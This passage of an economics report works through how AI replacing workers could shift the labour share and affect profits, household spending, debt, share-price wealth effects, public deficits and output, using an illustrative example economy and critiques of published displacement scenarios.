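Kalecki's reading is also relevant to Flight's reply, which did not explain where the higher margins would come from. If every firm cuts wages and demand determines output, margins rise across the economy only to the extent that someone's spending creates them.

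### One firm, then every firm

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* describes a firm that replaces some of its staff with AI. The $120 million in sales in the table is this report's assumption, added to show the profit.

| $ million | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Staff | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| AI services | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| Profit | 15 | 30 | +15 |

The $30 million of lost wages becomes $15 million of revenue for AI suppliers and $15 million of profit for the firm, provided its sales hold. If the laid-off workers have the tax rate and spending habits of the example economy, and find no other income, they pay $6 million less in tax, save $2.4 million less and spend $21.6 million less. The lost spending is spread across shops, landlords and restaurants around the country, so little of it reduces the sales of the firm that made the cuts.

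Now suppose every firm in the example economy cuts its wage bill by 30 percent, so that total wages fall from 60 to 42. Half of the 18 saved goes to AI suppliers, and their customers keep the other half as profit. The suppliers are firms too, so if they hire nobody new, total profits rise by 18 before tax, or 14.4 after tax. This again assumes that sales stay at 100.

Workers' consumption falls by about 13, while owners, with their higher incomes, consume about 5.8 more. The remaining 7.2 of output has no buyer unless investment, the government deficit or exports rise by that amount, or households save less. If these changes don't close the gap and government purchases stay at 22, output falls. After-tax profits then rise by only about 8, and even that rise depends partly on the deficit widening as tax revenue shrinks.

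The fees that firms pay for AI services cannot fill the gap, because each fee is a cost to one firm and equal revenue to another, which leaves total profits unchanged. A supplier that builds a data centre does add to total profits, because the builders and equipment makers earn revenue before the supplier records a matching cost.

In a simpler economy, cutting wages gains firms nothing as a group. Blecker (2024), in *Monopoly, Inequality, and the Economy*, gives a teaching model with no government or trade, in which workers spend all their wages and investment is fixed. Some consumption is also independent of current income. Multiplying the model's output by the profit share gives

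total profits = (investment + independent consumption) / (1 − owners' propensity to consume)

Total profits in this model do not depend on the profit share. If investment and independent consumption total 24 and owners spend 40 percent of their profits, total profits are 40, whether that is 40 percent of an output of 100 or 50 percent of an output of 80. Higher margins therefore shrink the economy without raising total profits. Real firms gain more from wage cuts than the model implies, because workers would have saved part of the lost wages or paid it in taxes instead of spending it all.

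In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic argues that profits could not survive if wages disappeared altogether. He says it is unclear who would buy the output, so demand would be too low and the profit rate would fall to zero or close to it, unless labour-intensive work expanded elsewhere or governments redistributed income on a huge scale. In reply, a reader used Kalecki's equation to point out that investment and owners' consumption can sustain profits without any wages.

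The accounts can balance even if owners receive all the income. In the example economy, with output of 100, owners would then have 80 after tax and would consume 32. With government purchases still at 22, investment would have to be 46. Profits after tax would equal investment plus the government deficit plus owners' consumption (46 + 2 + 32 = 80). But firms would have to more than double their investment while household consumption fell from 56 to 32, and it is hard to see why they would want so much new capacity.

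### Record profits alongside falling household spending

Profits can reach a record while household spending falls if other sources of profit grow enough. The next table shows an investment boom in the example economy, where the labour share drops from 60 to about 52 percent and all spending habits stay the same.

| | Original year | Investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 22 | 26 |
| + Government deficit | 2 | 1.6 |
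| + Owners' consumption | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| − Workers' saving | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| = After-tax profits | 32 | 38.9 |
| Household consumption | 56 | 54 |
| Output | 100 | 102 |

Profits rise by more than a fifth while consumption falls by almost 4 percent. In these accounts, the pattern repeats in later years if investment stays at 26 and the labour share stops falling. If the labour share keeps falling, consumption declines again, and investment has to rise again to keep output constant.

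US corporate profits are currently at a record, but spending has not fallen. Corporate earnings reached an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They grew 23 percent in a year, while nominal GDP grew 6 percent. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, considers their share of output too high to support Wall Street's hopes of further large gains. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, reports that the after-tax share was 12.2 percent, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024.

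Pay has not kept up. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that it made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Household spending still rose that quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that inflation-adjusted spending stalled in October and the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. One month does not establish a trend, but a lasting rise in household saving would reduce profits unless another source made up for it.

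### American AI investment and its financing

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That pace equals about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

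This is only a rough measure of AI investment in the United States. It leaves out other companies that build data centres, and it includes foreign projects and Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

Suppose one of these companies spends 100 on a data centre, of which 60 goes on imported hardware, 25 on construction workers' wages and 15 on the builder's profit. The workers pay 5 in tax, save 2 and spend 18 on cinema tickets. The cinemas have no extra costs, so all 18 is profit. Domestic firms have then made 33 in profit before tax, while the company that paid for the data centre has not yet recorded any cost. Profits rise further when the owners of the building firm and the cinemas spend some of this money.

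But AI investment by the four companies cannot explain most of the recent rise in profits. Annual profits rose 23 percent, or about $830 billion. The four companies' spending rose by about $380 billion at an annual rate, so even if they had imported nothing, it would have directly contributed less than half of the rise in profits. The shrinking household surplus probably helped too, since a fall in household saving adds to profits in the same way as a rise in investment.

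For years these companies could pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses, but this is becoming harder. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A company in that position has to run down its cash, borrow, sell shares or find someone else to own the buildings. Meta, for example, has committed to provide a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them once they are ready.

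A builder earns the same revenue whether its customer pays with savings or a loan, but the source of the money affects how long the boom can last, because lenders and shareholders can refuse to keep funding it. Long contracts make a sudden stop harder. At the end of the third quarter, Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin.

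### How long investment could replace household spending

A 2 percent fall in American consumption would remove about $440 billion of spending a year. The four companies' spending will increase by about $270 billion if it reaches $1 trillion in 2027. That would offset a 1.2 percent fall in consumption if all the extra money went to American suppliers, but only a 0.5 percent fall if 60 percent of it went on imports.

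If consumption kept falling, investment would have to grow by a similar amount every year to keep GDP level. If consumption fell by 2 percent a year with no extra imports, AI investment would have to reach about $2.2 trillion after three years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects industry-wide infrastructure spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Spending on that scale could support a scenario like Citrini's for a few years. But if imports took 60 percent of each extra dollar of investment, investment would have to rise by $1.1 trillion a year and would approach $2 trillion after one year.

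Total profits can keep rising even if GDP drops slightly, because a falling labour share leaves firms with a larger share of income. These calculations therefore test whether output can hold up, but they are somewhat too harsh as a test of whether profits can.

### When AI investment levels off or falls

If AI investment stops growing but stays high, GDP loses a source of growth but doesn't necessarily shrink. Profits are more vulnerable because of depreciation, the yearly cost firms record as their equipment ages. The profits equation above leaves out this cost, but companies deduct it from their reported earnings, and BEA deducts it from its headline measure of profits. Servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65 percent of Google's technical investment in the third quarter, generally have useful lives of six years.

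Suppose a company spends 60 a year on servers and records a sixth of each purchase as a cost each year for six years, starting with the year of purchase. In year 7 it halves its spending.

| Year | Spending on servers | Depreciation | Net effect on total profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 55 | −25 |

With steady spending, the boost to profits after depreciation is gone by year 6. While spending grows as fast as it did in 2026, depreciation lags far behind, so current profits include revenue from data centres whose costs will mostly appear later. The company may cover those costs by selling AI services. But if its customers are other firms, its revenue is their cost, and the sales don't raise total profits unless they lead to more spending elsewhere.

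A fall in investment also weakens demand. Suppose investment in the example economy drops from 26 back to 22 after the boom, while the labour share stays at 52 percent. Output falls from 102 to 93.5 and consumption from 54 to 49.5. After-tax profits before depreciation fall from 38.9 to 35.6. They fall by less than investment because tax revenue shrinks and the government's deficit widens from 1.6 to 3.3. If the government cut its purchases to keep the deficit from widening, profits would fall further.

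Because the United States imports hardware, foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss. For the same reason, the boom adds less to American profits.

The recession of 1990 shows how an investment slump can spread. Levy and colleagues say almost no forecasters expected it at the end of 1989, because interest rates were not rising and unsold goods were not piling up quickly. But a property bubble was deflating, and companies with too much capacity were cutting investment. Falling investment reduced profits and made loans harder to repay, so banks tightened lending and investment fell further. The recession began in July 1990 and officially ended in March 1991, but profit margins and employment kept deteriorating for another year.

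Levy and colleagues wrote their account several years later to support their own forecasting method, so it is not an independent test of that method. Many people at the time blamed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait instead. The mechanism is still relevant to data centres, especially now that some of the largest builders are spending more cash than they bring in. Lower profits would make them more dependent on outside finance just as lenders had more reason to withhold it.

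## How long can borrowing, share prices or public deficits hold spending up?

When wages fall, spending other than investment can also fill the gap. Workers can borrow, shareholders can spend some of their gains, and the government can run a larger deficit. All three change what somebody owns or owes, so how long they can last depends on balance sheets.

Suppose the labour share in the example economy drops from 60 to 45 percent, while investment and government purchases stay at 22 each. For output to stay at 100, households must still consume 56.

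| | Original year | Labour share 45%, old habits | Labour share 45%, workers borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' after-tax income | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Workers' consumption | 43.2 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| Owners' consumption | 12.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Total consumption | 56 | 50 | 56 |
| Workers' saving | 4.8 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| Owners' saving | 19.2 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

With their old spending habits, households would consume only 50, and 6 of output would have no buyer.

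### Household debt

If workers fill the whole gap, they spend 38.4 a year on an income of 36 and borrow the other 2.4 from the owners, usually through a bank. Owners now save 26.4, of which 22 goes to firms, 2 to the government and 2.4 to workers.

The accounts balance every year, but the debt keeps growing. Suppose workers pay 5 percent interest and borrow the money for that too.

| End of year | Debt | Share of workers' after-tax income | Interest due the next year |
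|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 7% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 37% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 30.2 | 84% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 220% | 4.0 |

These figures leave out the income that interest shifts from workers to owners. Owners would spend part of it, so workers could borrow slightly less and still hold spending up.

If lenders refuse new loans after ten years, workers lose the 2.4 they were borrowing to spend and must also pay 1.5 in interest from their income. Their consumption falls by 10 percent, from 38.4 to 34.5, before any further effect on output. Without the debt they could have spent their whole income of 36, so ten years of borrowing only postponed the fall in spending and left them with 1.5 a year less to spend.

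American households already owed $19.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, including $13.4 trillion of mortgages, according to *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026). The New York Fed takes this total from credit reports. The Financial Accounts, which cover more kinds of borrowing, put household debt at $21.4 trillion. The New York Fed total equals roughly 80 percent of disposable income, close to the level that workers in the example reach after ten years.

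Borrowing 2.4 percent of American GDP would mean borrowing about $800 billion a year, whereas household debt rose by only about $300 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Payments on existing household debt are fairly low, though. The Federal Reserve's *Household Debt Service Ratios* put required payments of interest and principal at 11.16 percent of disposable income in early 2026, down from a peak of 15.85 percent at the end of 2007. Mortgages account for 5.88 percentage points of the 2026 figure. In *Here Come the HELOCs*, Richter (2026) estimates that housing debt was 57.4 percent of disposable income in the second quarter, down from more than 90 percent in 2007.

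So there is room to borrow more, but these averages cover all households and would miss much of the strain in an automation scenario. In the example, workers' after-tax income falls by a quarter while total after-tax income stays at 80. A ratio based on total income would not change at first, but debt payments that used to take 12 percent of a worker's income would now take 16 percent.

Recent borrowers also look safe by the usual measures. Most new mortgages go to people with credit scores above 760, as McBride (2026) shows in *Q3 NY Fed Report*. But credit scores reflect past repayment, so they are weaker evidence of whether someone will keep repaying when their occupation is disappearing.

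A Mortgage Bankers Association survey found that 4.42 percent of home loans were behind on payments in the third quarter, up from 3.99 percent a year earlier (quoted in McBride 2026, *MBA*). The association's head of industry analysis notes that this rate closely follows unemployment, which was only 4.1 percent in October but reaches 10.2 percent in Citrini's scenario. Lenders would then face higher losses just as displaced workers needed more credit.

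### Share prices and spending

A holding gain, such as a rise in share prices, makes owners richer without any saving. The transaction-flow matrix does not include holding gains, but they can still affect the flows.

Suppose owners in the example economy hold shares worth 200 and share prices rise by 10 percent, a gain of 20. If they spend an extra 3 cents a year for every dollar of new wealth, their consumption rises by 0.6 and their saving falls by 0.6. The flow table shows the fall in saving but not the capital gain that caused it, so a model needs the revaluation account to explain the change.

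The extra spending also needs cash, which a higher share price does not provide. An owner can get it by saving less out of income, borrowing against the shares, or selling some to a buyer who has cash. Bigot and Espic (2026) add in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* that richer households can get credit more easily and feel less need to save for emergencies.

At 3 cents per dollar, filling the gap of 6 would take a gain of 200, or twice a year's output. Share prices would have to rise once by enough to produce this gain, then stay there. Twice American GDP is about $66 trillion. *Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from the nonprofit Predistribution Initiative, values the whole US stock market at about $69 trillion, so share prices would have to roughly double.

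Profits would not grow enough to justify a rise in share prices of that size. With output held at 100, cutting the labour share to 45 percent raises profits before tax from 40 to 55, or by 37.5 percent. If American share prices rose in proportion, shareholders would gain about $26 trillion and spend around $780 billion more a year. That is 2.4 percent of GDP, or two-fifths of the gap.

Estimates of how much people spend out of each dollar of share gains range from about 1 cent to 5 cents. RSM's *The Real Economy* gives 1.18 cents, and Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reports Bigot and Espic's estimate of about 2.7 cents. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives 4 cents, and Northern Trust's *The world depends on wealth effects* cites 5 cents from Moody's.

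All of these estimates are hard to interpret because good economic news can raise share prices and spending at the same time, even if neither causes the other. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing parts of the United States where residents own different amounts of stock. When the market rose, areas with more stock wealth gained jobs in industries that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell to the whole country. One would expect this if shareholders were spending more near home. The results imply that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year, and this estimate probably deserves the most weight.

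In Citrini's scenario, share prices fall by 38 percent, which would wipe about $26 trillion off a $69 trillion market. The table shows the effect on yearly consumption, which is currently about $22.5 trillion.

| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Fall in consumption | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 1.18 | $310 billion | 1.4% |
| Bigot and Espic | 2.7 | $710 billion | 3.1% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $840 billion | 3.7% |
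| Oxford Economics | 4 | $1,050 billion | 4.7% |
| Northern Trust, from Moody's | 5 | $1,310 billion | 5.8% |

These falls are somewhat too large for the United States alone, because foreigners own some of the shares.

Rising share prices have supported American consumption. Bigot and Espic estimate that rising wealth produced about half of its 2.1 percent growth in 2025. They fitted their model to data from 1990 to 2019, so the estimate assumes that households still respond to wealth as they did then. If it is right, share prices would only have to stop rising for consumption growth to slow sharply.

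Sources differ on whether the effect of stock wealth on spending is getting stronger. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) cites estimates that spending per dollar of wealth fell from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019 because wealth became more concentrated. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) finds that total consumption now responds more strongly to stock wealth. Both can be true if households spend less of each dollar of wealth but own far more in shares.

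AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. By mid-November the S&P 500 was about 5 percent below its recent high and the technology-heavy Nasdaq about 11 percent below (Marketplace, *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending*, 2026). AI shares fell again on 25 November despite signs of a strong economy (Bomey, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*, 2026).

Falling share prices should have had only a modest effect on spending so far. Econbrowser estimates that a stock market loss of $3 trillion in one week of early November would lower yearly consumption by $80 billion, or less than half a percent. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that Capital Economics expects a longer decline, with the S&P 500 17 percent below its October peak at the end of 2027. A decline of that size across the whole market would be a loss of nearly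 $12 trillion. At the same ratio, about 2.7 cents per dollar lost, it would reduce consumption by about 1.4 percent.

The same consultancy expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028. Because investment and share prices both depend on expected profits from AI, they could stop supporting spending at about the same time.

Share gains also go mostly to households that aren't at risk of missing mortgage payments. The richest tenth of American households own about 90 percent of shares and mutual funds, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. A rising market can therefore keep total consumption up while displaced workers cut back.

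### Public deficits

Some government support needs no new law. When output falls, tax revenue falls too, and more people claim benefits. Economists call these effects automatic stabilisers. If output in the example economy drops by 5, tax revenue drops by 1, so households and firms lose only 4 of after-tax income.

Tax-based stabilisers respond to falling output but do little about a falling labour share. If wages drop from 60 to 45 while output stays at 100, workers lose a quarter of their income but the budget doesn't change. The government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, so it still collects 20 in tax.

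Unemployment benefits would help, but most American states pay them for no more than about six months. That suits a short recession better than the most disruptive scenario in Harvard GSAS's *How AI might impact economy and what government could do about it*, in which more of the job losses are permanent and more people leave the labour force.

The government could instead fill the gap with a transfer to workers. Keeping output at 100 this way would raise the deficit from 2 to 8.67 percent of output. Owners would have the savings to buy most of the extra bonds. The main concern is how large the debt becomes relative to the economy.

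Each year the government's debt grows by its total deficit, which includes interest. Dividing by output gives

b = b₋₁ / (1 + g) + d

where b is debt as a share of output, b₋₁ is the same ratio a year earlier, d is the total deficit as a share of output, and g is the growth rate of nominal output. The ratio stops changing when

b = d × (1 + g) / g

A permanent deficit doesn't have to make the debt ratio rise forever, as long as the economy grows. With growth of 4 percent, debt eventually settles at 52 percent of output if the deficit is 2 percent, and at 225 percent if the deficit is 8.67 percent.

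The level at which debt settles depends heavily on growth. With the larger deficit, debt would settle at 442 percent of output if nominal output grew by only 2 percent a year, perhaps because AI kept pushing prices down, and at 117 percent if output grew by 8 percent.

These results also assume that the government holds its total deficit steady, which becomes harder as interest takes up more of it. If debt starts at 52 percent of output and the interest rate is 3 percent, interest costs 1.5 percent of output, leaving a primary deficit (the deficit before interest) of 7.17 percent to support spending. By the time debt reaches 225 percent, interest costs 6.5 percent of output and the primary deficit falls to about 2.2 percent. The government would have to cut benefits or raise taxes to reduce the primary deficit that much. The bondholders who receive the interest are also likely to spend less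 of it than workers would.

If the government keeps the primary deficit at 7.17 percent instead, debt grows faster. All columns in the table assume growth of 4 percent.

| Debt as % of output | Total deficit fixed at 8.67% | Primary deficit fixed at 7.17%, interest 3% | Primary deficit fixed at 7.17%, interest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| After 10 years | 108 | 116 | 132 |
| After 20 years | 146 | 174 | 220 |
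| Eventually | 225 | about 750 | no limit |

When the interest rate is above the growth rate, existing debt grows faster than the economy even if the government borrows only to pay interest. Under a permanent primary deficit, the debt ratio then never stabilises. But ten years of support leads to similar debt in all three cases, so the interest rate matters much more for a permanent transfer than for a temporary one.

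The equation does not predict when investors would demand higher interest. Japan's gross public debt has been above 200 percent of GDP for years, so 225 percent is possible, but a country that borrows in a foreign currency could get into trouble at a much lower ratio.

The United States would start from a deficit well above 2 percent of GDP. At the end of 2025, the combined deficit of all levels of government was about 7 percent. With 4 percent growth, a 7 percent deficit leads to debt of about 180 percent of GDP, even without any new support for displaced workers.

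Taxes could pay for part of the transfer. *Modeling ghost GDP* calculates that a 3 percent tax on $3 trillion of AI revenue would raise $90 billion, enough to cover at most 35 percent of the lost consumption in its mildest scenario and 3 percent in its harshest.

### One mortgage default

If borrowing stops and share prices fall, some households will default. Losses can then show up on several balance sheets, so it is easy to count them more than once.

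Suppose a woman buys a house for $500,000 with a $400,000 mortgage. Layoffs in her town then push the value of the house down to $300,000. She loses her job and stops paying the mortgage, so the bank sells the house for $300,000 and loses $100,000. For simplicity, assume an insurer owns all the bank's shares and a pension fund owns all of the insurer's. The pension fund pays its members whatever its investments are worth.

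The table leaves out the $300,000 that the buyer of the house pays and the bank receives. It treats shares as a liability of the company that issued them, as in the balance-sheet matrix.

| $ thousand | Borrower | Bank | Insurer | Pension fund | Pension savers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in assets | −200 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −600 |
| Change in liabilities | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −400 |
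| Change in net worth | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −200 |

The borrower loses the $100,000 she had put into the house. The bank's loss passes through the insurer and the pension fund to the savers, who also lose $100,000. Together they lose $200,000, which equals the fall in the house's value, whereas adding up everyone's lost assets would give $600,000.

If the insurer had guaranteed the mortgage, it would pay the bank $100,000 and the bank would lose nothing. Adding the bank's bad loan to the insurer's payment would again count the same loss twice.

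In the United States, taxpayers would bear much of the loss from mortgage defaults. Richter estimates that the government backs about 65 percent of mortgages, while private investors carry the risk on 15 percent and banks and credit unions on less than 20 percent. Defaults would therefore hurt the banks less than in 2008 but add more to public debt.

Defaults can also cause new losses. A bank that has lost money may refuse a loan to a builder, who then lays off staff. A stress test should count the output those workers would have produced as an additional loss.

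### Are the losses in *Modeling ghost GDP* real?

The working paper tests four scenarios in which AI displaces workers or makes their jobs worse. In the Light scenario, unemployment doesn't rise, but about 16 million people move into insecure work. In the Aggressive scenario, unemployment reaches 20 percent. The headline losses range from $15–18 trillion to $62–72 trillion.

| $ trillion | Light | Aggressive |
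|---|---|---|
| Household defaults | 0.13–0.15 | 0.73–0.96 |
| Corporate defaults | 0.28 | 0.92–1.1 |
| Falling prices of corporate bonds | 0.80 | 2.5–3.8 |
| Falling share prices | 13.6–17.2 | 57.4–66.0 |
| *Sum of these four* | *14.8–18.4* | *61.6–71.9* |
| Retirement assets | 5.6–7.2 | 23.9–27.9 |
| Insurers' assets | 0.43–0.61 | 1.9–2.5 |
| *Sum of all six* | *20.8–26.2* | *87.4–102.3* |

The first four lines add up to the headline figures, so the paper appears to leave pension and insurance losses out of the total. Leaving them out is correct, because pension funds and insurers lose money mainly on shares and bonds that the first four lines already include. Adding all six lines would have raised the total by about 40 percent.

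The headline figure probably still counts some losses twice. Suppose a bond's price falls from 100 to 70 because investors expect the company to default. If the company then defaults and repays 70, investors have lost 30, but adding the price fall to the default loss would give 60. Household defaults also overlap with falls in share prices, because bad loans reduce the value of banks. However, removing all defaults and bond losses would lower the headline figure by only 7 or 8 percent.

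Over 90 percent of the total comes from share prices, which fall by 20 to 25 percent in the Light scenario and 83 to 96 percent in the Aggressive one. Mitra and Rapach consider falls of up to 50 percent.

Even the Light figure is hard to justify. In that scenario, workers lose about $160 billion a year in wages, and GDP falls by about 1 percent, or $330 billion. If profits fell by the full $330 billion a year forever, and investors discounted future profits at 5 percent, companies would be worth $6.6 trillion less. The paper's estimate is at least twice that. Panic could push prices down further, but that is an assumption about investors that we can't confirm from balance sheets.

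The paper's treatment of profits is a larger problem. Delilah Rothenberg, who leads the Predistribution Initiative, writes in ImpactAlpha that the figures are not forecasts and that the model deliberately excludes the productivity gains AI might bring to firms. This isolates the damage from lost wages, but share prices depend on profits, and firms adopt AI partly to lower wage costs. When every firm in the example economy cut its wage bill by 30 percent, output fell but after-tax profits still rose by about 8. A model that leaves out the savings to firms therefore can't show whether their shares would fall.

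## When does a lower wage share reduce output, and does the fall stop by itself?

If the labour share in the example economy falls from 60 to 45 percent and households keep their spending habits, demand falls 6 short of the economy's output of 100. Whether a recession follows depends on the model's closure, which is the choice of which variable adjusts to close the gap.

### One fall in the labour share, three outcomes

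The table shows what happens if output adjusts, if investment adjusts, and if the government keeps output at 100 by paying workers an untaxed transfer.

| | Original year | Output adjusts | Investment adjusts | Government pays a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 39.6 | 45 | 45 |
| Profits before tax | 40 | 48.4 | 55 | 55 |
| Transfer to workers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.67 |
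| Workers' consumption | 43.2 | 28.5 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| Owners' consumption | 12.8 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Investment | 22 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| Government purchases | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Government deficit | 2 | 4.4 | 2 | 8.67 |
| Household saving | 24 | 26.4 | 30 | 30.67 |

If output adjusts, it must be 88, because firms and the government buy 44 and households buy half of output. Consumption falls by 12, to 44. Half of that fall comes directly from the lower labour share and half from the recession, because each lost sale also reduces someone's income. Wages fall by a third, since workers get a smaller share of a smaller output, but profits rise by 21 percent.

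As in Blecker's teaching model, the higher profit share lowers the multiplier, the output that each dollar of investment or government purchases supports. Here the multiplier falls from 2.27 to 2.

If investment adjusts, firms buy the missing 6 themselves and there is no recession, but workers' consumption still falls by a quarter.

Workers spend only 90 percent of the transfer, so it has to be larger than the gap of 6. In the United States, a transfer of 6.67 percent of GDP would cost about $2.2 trillion a year. How much it raised public debt in the long run would depend on growth and interest rates. If the government taxed owners to pay for the transfer instead, it would have to move 12 from owners to workers. Workers would then consume 10.8 more and owners 4.8 less, which would close the gap, and both groups' after-tax incomes would return to where they started.

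In every column, output equals total spending, and household saving equals investment plus the government's deficit, so we can't use the accounts to determine which outcome to expect. The accounts also balance for mixtures of these outcomes. For example, if investment rises by 3 and the government pays no transfer, output is 94.

### What could raise investment?

The usual response to falling sales is for the central bank to cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for firms. In the example economy, investment has to rise by 27 percent to make up for the lost sales. If each one-point cut raised investment by 5 percent, the central bank would need to cut rates by about five points.

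*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), the original text of Citrini's scenario, includes a small move in this direction. The yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent in four months as investors anticipate weaker consumption. If investment responded to interest rates as assumed above, this fall would raise investment by about 1.2 and leave output at 90 instead of 88.

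Falling prices could also help. Suppose competition forces firms to pass on all their savings, so prices fall by 25 percent while total wages fall from 60 to 45. Wages then buy as much as before, and the labour share returns to 60 percent. Owners don't keep the gains, so the demand problem doesn't arise. But if wages fall further, in proportion to prices, the labour share stays at 45 percent. People who hold cash and government bonds can then buy more, but borrowers find their debts harder to repay. General-equilibrium models differ in how quickly prices adjust and how much this helps.

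Expected sales could raise or lower investment. Firms might build data centres to meet demand they expect years from now, even while shops are losing customers. But a firm with idle equipment has little reason to buy more. Josef Steindl, an economist whose work Blecker draws on, considered spare capacity a major constraint on investment. If firms in the example economy always invested 22 percent of output, investment would shrink along with sales, and output would fall to about 79 instead of 88.

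*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that output stays at its potential and that investment absorbs whatever households save, so automation can't cause a recession through weak demand. The paper acknowledges that this excludes what is arguably the outcome writers on displacement fear most. It also warns that its results on who ends up owning the capital describe an extreme case in which owners reinvest fully. The model can be useful for studying ownership, but its lack of a recession isn't evidence against Citrini.

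### Wage-led and profit-led demand

Economists call demand wage-led if a lower labour share reduces output, and profit-led if it raises output. In the example economy, moving a dollar of after-tax income from workers to owners reduces consumption by 50 cents, because workers would have spent 90 cents of it and owners spend 40. Demand is therefore wage-led if each extra dollar of after-tax profit raises investment by less than 50 cents, and profit-led if it raises investment by more.

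| Extra investment per extra dollar of after-tax profit | Investment | Output with a labour share of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 88 |
| 25 cents | 24.2 | 92.3 |
| 50 cents | 28 | 100 |
| 60 cents | 30.5 | 105.1 |

The response of investment to profits is hard to measure because investment itself creates profits. The two would move together even if higher profits never led any firm to invest more.

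Trade can make demand more profit-led. If lower labour costs let a country's firms undercut foreign rivals, its net exports rise and make up for some of the lost consumption. This can't work for every country at once, since one country's trade surplus is another's deficit.

The effect on investment may also depend on why profits rose. A software company whose profits rise because it has found something useful to build with AI will probably invest more. A supermarket that has replaced its accounts department with AI, and whose customers are losing their jobs, may pay a larger dividend instead. A single estimate of how investment responds to profits across the whole economy would miss this difference, and an estimate from past decades might not apply to AI.

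### How much more do workers spend than owners?

The size of the recession depends heavily on the assumed gap of 50 cents. The next table varies the gap while keeping total consumption in the original year at 56. It assumes investment and government purchases stay fixed.

| Gap between workers' and owners' propensities to consume | Output with a labour share of 45% |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.3 |
| 0.25 | 93.6 |
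| 0.50 | 88.0 |
| 0.70 | 84.0 |

Chen uses 0.85 for income from labour and 0.15 for income from capital, a gap of 0.70. Chen acknowledges that empirical estimates for capital income are higher, at 0.30 to 0.40. Using 0.35 would reduce the gap to 0.50, as in the example economy.

Most evidence on spending doesn't separate wages from profits. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) estimates from American data for 1964 to 2011 that households spend about 65 cents of each dollar of income other than government transfers. This figure covers salaries, dividends and interest together. The paper assumes rather than estimates that households spend transfers in full.

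They find a much clearer divide for wealth. Each extra dollar of wealth raises yearly spending by 0.8 cents among the highest-income fifth of households and by 7.5 cents among everyone else. An extra dollar of wealth held in shares raises yearly spending by only slightly more than 1 cent, near the bottom of the range of other estimates.

Owners' spending also depends on whether companies pay out their profits. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2018) used Swedish wealth-tax records, which listed each household's shares from 1999 to 2007. To avoid confusing cause and effect, it calculated the gains and dividends each household would have received had it kept its earlier portfolio. Households spent 40 to 60 percent of dividends, whatever their wealth. The wealthiest 30 percent spent about 3 percent of gains on shares they had not sold. The poorer half spent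 23 percent of such gains, but they owned less than 7 percent of all shares.

Owners in the example economy spend 40 percent of their profits, which matches the low end of the Swedish range for dividends. But the example assumes that firms pay out all their profits. If firms instead keep half of each after-tax dollar and their shares rise by the same 50 cents, owners spend 20 cents of the dividend and 1.5 cents of the gain, or 21.5 cents in all. The gap between what workers and owners spend from each after-tax dollar then widens from 50 cents to nearly 70. An AI boom in which companies retain most of their profits could therefore be worse for consumption than one in which they pay large dividends, unless they invest the money.

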